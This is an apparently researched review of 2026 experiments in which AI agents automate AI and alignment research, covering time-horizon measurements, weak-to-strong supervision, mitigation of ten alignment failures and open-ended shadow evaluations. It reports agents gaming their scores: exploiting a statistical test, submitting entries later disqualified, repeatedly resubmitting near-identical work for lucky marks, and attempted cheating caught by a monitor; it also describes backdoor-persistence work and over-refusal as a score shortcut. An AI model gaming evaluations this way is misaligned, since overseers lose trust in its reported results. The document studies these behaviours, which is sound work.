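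The August runs add better evidence. METR found that people had invented the core idea in a third of the records after the first 20, while Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in 153 agent runs. METR and Prime Intellect judged novelty by different standards, and the human records come from more than a year of work by many people who could read each other's code. Even so, if agents were as inventive as the human competitors, at least one of those runs would probably have produced a new method.

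Inventive changes contributed less to the score than simpler ones. Training became 31 times faster overall, and shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21. Because the gains multiply, the deep changes and the breakthrough account for a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the measured progress therefore came from the kinds of changes that agents can now contribute. But the score includes only the minutes Muon saved in this contest, and its use in much larger models may well be more valuable than all the other records together.

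In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing people with agents by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It estimated that a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that spends $10,000 would therefore need to achieve an improvement of about 4% to match people, ignoring what people spend on computing. The result also depends on where the agent starts. Prime Intellect mentions a similar test by the company Intology, in which agents with 2.7 days and no internet recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

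### Time horizons

METR's time horizon combines results from more than a hundred tasks into one figure. Most of the tasks concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, some of them come from RE-Bench, and a program can score them all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

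P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If β were 1, an agent would succeed on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR hires start each task with no prior context, like a new contractor, so someone who already knew the code would often need less time. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near an agent's horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

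By 2026 the task set could no longer measure the best models well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times were guesses. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

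*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also notes that models still fell short on work that calls for judgement. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. By Cotra's account, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which is less than a fourfold increase a year.

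The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

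Time horizons can double steadily while AI's ability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

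A bigger doubt is whether horizons on tidy, machine-scored tasks carry over to real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by METR's trend is 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. Naam had to derive the METR figures from a different index of AI capability, so the ratios are rough. But METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result and not just what a program can check. A week-long horizon is strong evidence that agents can do long, well-specified engineering tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can take over a week of a researcher's job.

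### What someone has to decide first

In all three cases, people decided what would count as progress before any agent started work. The speedrun's founders chose the target loss of 3.28. PostTrainBench's designers chose six subjects. Honesty isn't one of them, so a model could do well in all six while flattering its users. As agents get better at raising scores, benchmark designers also have to put more work into keeping the scores meaningful. Prime Intellect found in earlier runs that agents exploited the number of samples to get past its statistical test. It now requires them to train the model eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss of 3.27859, which luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

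One reply is that a lot of real research starts from a number someone else chose, including much of safety engineering. Engineers try to catch more dangerous actions without raising more false alarms, to block more attempts at misuse, or to lower the rate of misaligned answers, as Kaczér and colleagues did. The speedrun supports this reply, since ordinary improvements brought most of the gain. Faster tools also help alignment researchers, even when the tools have nothing to do with alignment. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The advantage over working without AI could be larger. Many alignment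 experiments depend on scripts like this one.

The reply is right about much of the work, but it assumes that a score still measures the same thing after someone has optimised it. This is nearly true of the speedrun, where a loss of 3.28 on unseen text is the same achievement whichever optimiser produced it, and the main way to reach it without a real improvement is by luck. Alignment scores usually become less reliable when optimised. An agent that mixed in benign data could have scored well on the standard questions about emergent misalignment and still missed the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. Fixed-score experiments on alignment problems therefore need held-out tests that differ in kind from the questions the agent can see, whereas the speedrun only needs more text from the same source.

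## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave automated alignment researchers alignment tasks with fixed scoring. The agents worked on one long-standing problem in the April study and on ten common failures in the August study. Both studies compared the agents with human researchers and retested the agents' methods on new data.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

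People can tell whether a chatbot followed a simple instruction, but they may be unable to judge a million lines of code by a model that programs far better than they do. To study this problem before such models existed, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model. Their experiment has three steps:

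1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, the best the student could do with perfect supervision.

Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. Later papers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also use it.

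PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 4.6 / 20, or 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and it recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the models had to predict which chat answers people prefer, a task close to the one Anthropic's agents later worked on.

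The analogy with human supervision is also imperfect. A superhuman model will probably be able to predict human mistakes well and could learn to copy them, while today's large models may not predict a small model's mistakes well. Today's models were also trained on plenty of human-level work, so human-level performance may be easier to elicit from them than superhuman performance will be. Even a PGR of 1 would therefore not show that people can supervise a superhuman model.

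### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. The models had to pick the better of two chat answers. To set a human baseline, two team members spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best one reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

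Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and the code for the baseline methods. The agents could post findings on a shared forum, copy one another's code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers and the agents did not have equal chances. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a little over 100 hours, and they were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The commentary *takes on automating alignment* objects that people who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. Nobody has tested this, and it may well be true. But few research groups could spare people to run that many experiments on one problem, so the objection hardly reduces the agents' practical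 value. Wen and colleagues also say they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to propose such solutions themselves, which suggests a real saving of researchers' time, though they give no figure.

The 0.97 is probably a little too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test data to choose among their methods, and some of the winning margin may be luck. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the team had predicted. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified those entries. Tests on other data and other models are therefore more informative.

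### One of the agents' methods, and how far the methods transferred

The agents called one of their methods EM Posterior, after expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for estimating something hidden in stages. What is hidden here is which chat answer is really better. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, with several wordings of the question and both orders of the two answers. Three wordings give six readings, which together form a first guess.
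2. For each example, record how confident the teacher was, how strong and steady the student's guess was, and whether the two agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of that kind.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's guess by Bayes' rule.
5. Train the student on the combined labels, use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and update the labels. Do this twice.

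Bayes' rule in the fourth step says that:

P(answer | label) ∝ P(label | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the student's first guess gives answer A a 70% chance of being better. The teacher prefers B, and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The weight for A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so A now has a 0.28 / 0.46 = 61% chance. The method still favors A despite the teacher's preference, but with less confidence than the student had at first.

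EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. A much simpler method reached 0.68 by training first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident and then, more gently, on all of them. The ingredients of EM Posterior are familiar, although Wen and colleagues found some of the agents' ideas "alien". Burns and colleagues had already listed noise modelling among the common ways to learn from unreliable labels. The agents contributed a working combination of these ingredients and ran the many experiments needed to find it.

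The team then applied two of the best methods to mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. People could retune the settings but not change the methods. The top method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

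EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods, failed to transfer to a production model. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The student's first guesses were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the team had asked for them in only one simple way. Anthropic describes EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but it was well behind the leaders, so nobody has published a production test of the best one. A single trial can't settle whether such methods scale, but the result fits a pattern that Wen and colleagues saw throughout, in which the agents made use of peculiarities of their models and data.

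### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), targeted failures that developers already try to train out of their models. A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to work on each failure, after four other agents had surveyed the literature. In each round, each of the five picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and posted the score for the others to see. The agents could not copy behaviour from themselves or any stronger model into the one they were training.

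For each failure, people had picked three to five benchmarks. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of all n shares. Uneven improvement across benchmarks therefore lowers the score more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve at all, the overall score is zero.

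In an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the results varied a lot from one failure to another.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the held-out test | Share of gap closed on the scored benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Choices in text adventures | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive | 82% |
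| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | The model acts as an agent with tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar kind of disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | A different regulation, the GDPR | 57% |
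| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Unfamiliar games | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback over several turns | 26% |

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests, which the agents never saw. Methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The strictest check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios, talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved this rating for almost every failure and length of conversation. Several of these tests also differ in kind from anything the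 agents could optimise, which is necessary for held-out tests in alignment.

However, the results depended heavily on people's choice of benchmarks. In an extra experiment on prompt injection, Chen and colleagues scored a team on one benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training. Larger teams working on jailbreaks had the same problem, whichever single benchmark they optimised for.

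Higher scores did not always mean safer models, even with several benchmarks. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri rating of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether this pattern holds. If it does, the agents could have stopped much earlier with little loss.

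### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The team implemented every idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

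The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and a team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took an average of 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

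As Chen and colleagues stress, this is not a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents could learn from each score and try again. Even a good idea in machine learning usually needs many small corrections before it works. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The held-out tests rule out noise as the whole explanation, but the measured lead is certainly inflated.

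Anthropic highlights that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But this compares the agents' winning methods with everything six people submitted. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Those two methods were also very similar, as Chen and colleagues show by printing them side by side. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the targets. The human version concentrates on questions where the model had given in. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, so the model can't succeed just by contradicting whatever the user says. This refinement is clever, but a researcher might also have found one like it after a few failed attempts. The study shows that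 agents can make such refinements quickly and cheaply, but it provides much less evidence about whether they have better ideas than people.

### Why the agents' ideas converged

Agents that work in parallel tend to crowd into the same few approaches. Both studies measured this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i, such as self-training or data filtering. If agents use eight families equally, H is 3 bits. If 92% of their ideas are in one family and 8% in another, H is about 0.4 bits.

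In the April study, people could prevent this crowding with very little guidance. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Another nine agents got no directions, soon settled on a few ideas like self-training, and improved more slowly. This second team still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic, but fell well short of 0.97.

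In the August study, agents performed about equally well with or without human directions. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. On jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. These agents began with more variety than agents who shared one idea (1.9 bits against 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, variety had fallen to about 0.4 bits in every kind of team. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead.

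The results most likely differed because the problems were different. In weak-to-strong supervision, agents ran out of obvious ideas early and had to try less obvious ones to make progress. For most of the ten failures, the literature already contained an approach that worked and the remaining task was to improve it, so narrowing the range of ideas did little harm. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of a team's ideas and its score.

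The form of the guidance probably mattered too. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions and left them to work out an idea themselves, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs a complete proposal and told them to implement it faithfully before changing it. During development, Wen and colleagues had tried a similar approach, giving the agents specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and it worked much worse than vague directions.

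Another possible factor is that the August agents began every attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes from earlier ones. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that parallel agents working on general optimisation problems slowed down as their sessions grew, even when they could communicate, and that periodic resets helped. But the August agents' ideas narrowed despite the fresh sessions. Chance may also have contributed, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time.

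The August agents converged mostly on published ideas. The most extreme case was sycophancy, where 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. On two failures, however, the agents switched techniques midway when another began to score better. They also improved the published technique for sycophancy. They adjusted the model's internal activity to push it away from flattery, collected the less sycophantic answers that resulted, and trained the unadjusted model to match them.

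Agents could also produce less conventional methods when required to. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues reran the search but let agents train a method only if a Claude model rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. On the scored benchmarks, the novel methods matched or beat the conventional ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

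Claude models did all the rating, and the human researchers were trying to propose something that would work, not something new. So the ratings don't show that agents are more original than people, though they are evidence against the idea that agents can only repeat the literature. Anthropic suggests that enough variety might make up for a lack of research taste, but the agents here varied only their methods for reaching a goal that people had set.

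### Side effects and the test on Opus 4.8

The agents' methods made models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. But they tested instruction-following on only 200 prompts, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed. The reward-hacking method also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that instruction-following fell for all ten methods by chance. The earlier version of the paper stated that the methods preserved general ability, and the later version changed this to "largely preserving".

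A second side effect was excessive refusal, which the team had anticipated. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Because the easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, the team had added a check on how often it refused harmless ones. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. The best method overall scored 48.0 but failed because it made the model refuse too much, which was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the refusal check, the agents' best score would have been more than twice as high, but the model would have been less useful.

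Chen and colleagues also tested the agents on a commercial-quality model. They took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training and asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, to correct it. The agent could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closes 72%.

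This result is much better than the 0.5 points on Sonnet 4 in April, and it suggests that automated work on known failures can be useful beyond small models. But the 65% comes from the same kind of Petri audit that the agent was optimising, and it covers only ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many more. The team also did not check whether the improvement lasts through further reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

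### What people supplied

In both studies, people did the work that comes before the search for a method.

| Part of the research | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People, who took it from the 2023 paper | People, who chose ten widely studied failures |
| Measure | People, who reused PGR | People, who combined public benchmarks with checks for side effects |
| Test data | People | People |
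| Training data | People supplied the examples, the weak teacher labelled them | Agents, from public datasets, templates and the model's own answers |
| Starting directions | People, for the more successful team | Agents, with equal success |
| Methods, code and experiments | Agents | Agents |

Both teams had to prepare their problems carefully. Wen and colleagues removed patterns from their data that would have given away the answers, for example by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. Agents still found ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without using the teacher, so the team could use only the chat task for the main search. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Their monitoring found attempted cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 methods, and none of those methods became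 a reported result.

Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because a single objective score makes it unusually suitable for automation. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks, partly because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had warned that errors in harder-to-check work could go unnoticed. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems like these, but it also means that agents of this kind can start only after someone has noticed a failure and found a way to measure it. For example, nobody could have asked them to reduce emergent misalignment in January 2025, because it had not yet been named and there was no test for it.

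### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Independent researchers have begun to look at what agents do during such runs. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes three of its own runs. Each used a group of Claude agents that posted results to a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. To see what an agent was doing, the team copied its conversation midway and asked the copy about its current goal. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. Agents could lie in these interviews, but many were surprisingly frank.

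In the first run, agents taught a model bundles of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought every agent had done valuable work. The interviews revealed that one agent had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions, hoping for a lucky score. This did little harm to the overall result, but the researcher missed it despite knowing the task well, which suggests that people who supervise larger runs will miss more.

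In the second run, agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) that further training would not remove. They reached the top score almost immediately, so the team could no longer use its measure to distinguish good methods from better ones. The agents went on to design harder tests, improve their methods against them, and find a way to make the backdoor survive. A repeat run went much the same way. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and suspects that it went well because the agents had no score left to improve.

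This is the closest agents came to problem formulation in any of these experiments. They noticed that a measure had stopped being informative and replaced it without being told to. But people had already decided that the backdoor should survive further training, and the new tests were tougher versions of the old one. Choosing a stricter test of the same property is a smaller step than deciding which property matters. Still, a researcher would deserve credit for doing this, and the repeat makes luck an unlikely explanation.

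The third run had no objective measure. The team asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions by working with it, and had other models mark the drafts. The marks for identical drafts varied a good deal. The agents soon noticed and began resubmitting the same text in the hope of a better mark. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The team asked them to try something new, changed the marking scheme, and gave them a better draft by a human researcher. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a rerun with a different model and no interventions.

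The team acknowledges that the assignment may have encouraged this, because fixing the conclusion in advance may have implied that honest research was not the point. The agents were also capable of better work. After a restart cleared its memory of the competition, one of them began collecting and analysing posts from a research forum, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

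## Open-ended research questions given to agents

The third Arcadia Impact run was a poor test of how agents handle questions that have no score. A better test needs a real question, an answer the agent can't look up, and a judge who can recognize a good answer. Two groups ran tests closer to this in 2026, though people still chose the question in both.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research question of a completed paper that was not yet public. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, since the agents work on the same question as the original researchers without seeing what they did.

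They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first is alignment research, led by people at the UK AI Security Institute. It asks whether developers can split a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) into separate traits, then measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights. Personas matter for safety because they affect how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, including whether it cheats to earn reward. One way to get hold of a trait is to fine-tune a model to be, say, more cheerful, and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

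Δ(cheerful) = W(cheerful) − W(original)

The result is a direction in the space of possible weights. If it captures the trait well, adding half of it to the original model's weights should produce a mildly cheerful model, and adding the directions for two traits should produce a model with both traits.

The second paper, from a group at the University of Toronto, is on general machine learning. It studies TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as patient records. These models take some labelled rows and some unlabelled ones and fill in the missing labels without further training, but their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

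The team wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with full web access. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, a further budget for GPUs, and five days, later extended to six. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on the conference's form. Apart from logistics such as supplying credentials, the team intervened three times during the runs: to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for more readable drafts.

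### Two rejections

Both authors rejected the agents' papers and were confident about it.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example". The agent then proposed an alarm that ignores the model's internals, which Nguyen considered a rerun of existing methods. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, meaning it ranked a harmful change above a harmless one 76% of the time. On real changes its AUROC fell to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50.

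The personas agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and gave no principled reason for choosing them. It measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. David Africa, who graded the paper, objected that a model fine-tuned on cheerful text will use more cheerful words anyway, so the count may be weak evidence of control over the trait.

Yet this paper has the highest originality mark in the table, and both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to those they had started with themselves. The agents also did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented processors that kept crashing because of a missing directory, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email, and typeset the papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was the OpenClaw bug.

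One result interested Africa as a contribution to research on emergent misalignment. The agent fine-tuned models on the style of misaligned answers without the harmful content, and the models picked up the style but did not become broadly misaligned. Africa had not seen this published. But emergent misalignment is hard to produce reliably, and he suspected that the agent failed to produce it at all because its datasets were small and partly handwritten. The agent's own reviewing subagent also objected that finding no harmful action after training on a harmless tone is "close to definitional". It may be worth having a human team settle the matter with better data, which could take a few days.

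Africa also commented that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which was to build a space of traits that developers could search when training future personas. He said he would leave this comment out of a real review. The agent's brief asked for a method, evidence that the traits are independent, and a test on behaviour that nobody had trained directly, and the agent attempted all three. But the brief did not mention the paper's purpose, a part of the authors' framing that a new human colleague would probably have picked up in conversation.

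Twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results before the experiments. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%, with individual estimates from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected that if the agents failed, the cause would be poor creativity and judgement. The coauthors were too pessimistic about engineering, as nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Seven expected the agents to report results selectively, but the team found no evidence of this.

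### Where six days went

The personas run shows how an agent can start well, work without major technical trouble and still end up with little.

1. The agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. The first one gave some positive results, so it ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours.
2. It had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour nobody had trained. An early test found no effect, and it dropped the claim.
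3. It put more computing power into this negative result and repeated it on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.
4. Its reviewing subagent rated the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer demanded.
5. It then compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's headline claim.
6. It reported that the paper was finished, though below its own standard. The team gave it another 24 hours.
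7. It spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and stopped with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent.

Several of these steps are good scientific practice. The agent ran a fair test that it could fail, and accepted the result. Most of the trouble came on the first day, when both agents tested their ideas on small datasets, either handmade or artificially altered, and took a failed test as proof that the idea was wrong. Since they began with their most ambitious idea, each hasty rejection left them with a duller one. If a test detects a real effect only 20% of the time, it will reject a sound idea 80% of the time, and three sound ideas in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It used the remaining 110 hours or so to write a paper about why the task couldn't be done.

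Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. The AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient of three outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

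The agents' failures to use their budgets and follow instructions look easier to fix. Both agents spent less than half their model budget, although they could check it at any time, and both exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got the papers rejected. An outer program that restarts an agent when it stops early can address the underspending. Kirgis and colleagues built one for a second attempt at the TabPFN question, which used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for scaling up its best candidate or writing the paper. It did find and use a real dataset with a distribution shift, which was a clear improvement. But its experiments were still too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no new contribution.

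The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an agent locked into its early beliefs. The cause affects which work a researcher could delegate. If agents lack good ideas, a person has to supply them throughout. If they discard good ideas too soon, they might do much better work if a person reviewed the evidence after the first day and sent them back to an abandoned hypothesis. The authors' praise for the first hypotheses suggests that the agents do have good ideas. Nobody has tested this division of labour on these questions, but it could save a lot of time even though both agents failed alone. For example, Nguyen confirmed from experience that the internal signals the TabPFN agent had tried don't work, which a team starting that project might have been glad to learn in a day.

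### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI compared agents' results with those of an existing technique instead of using human graders. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

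A program computes the score, so this task is closer to a fixed-score task than the shadow evaluations are. Unlike the nanoGPT speedrun, it requires a new method, which Prime Intellect never saw in its 153 runs. The result is the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique that the agent achieves, and the speedrun's result is also a share.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only gains that came from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

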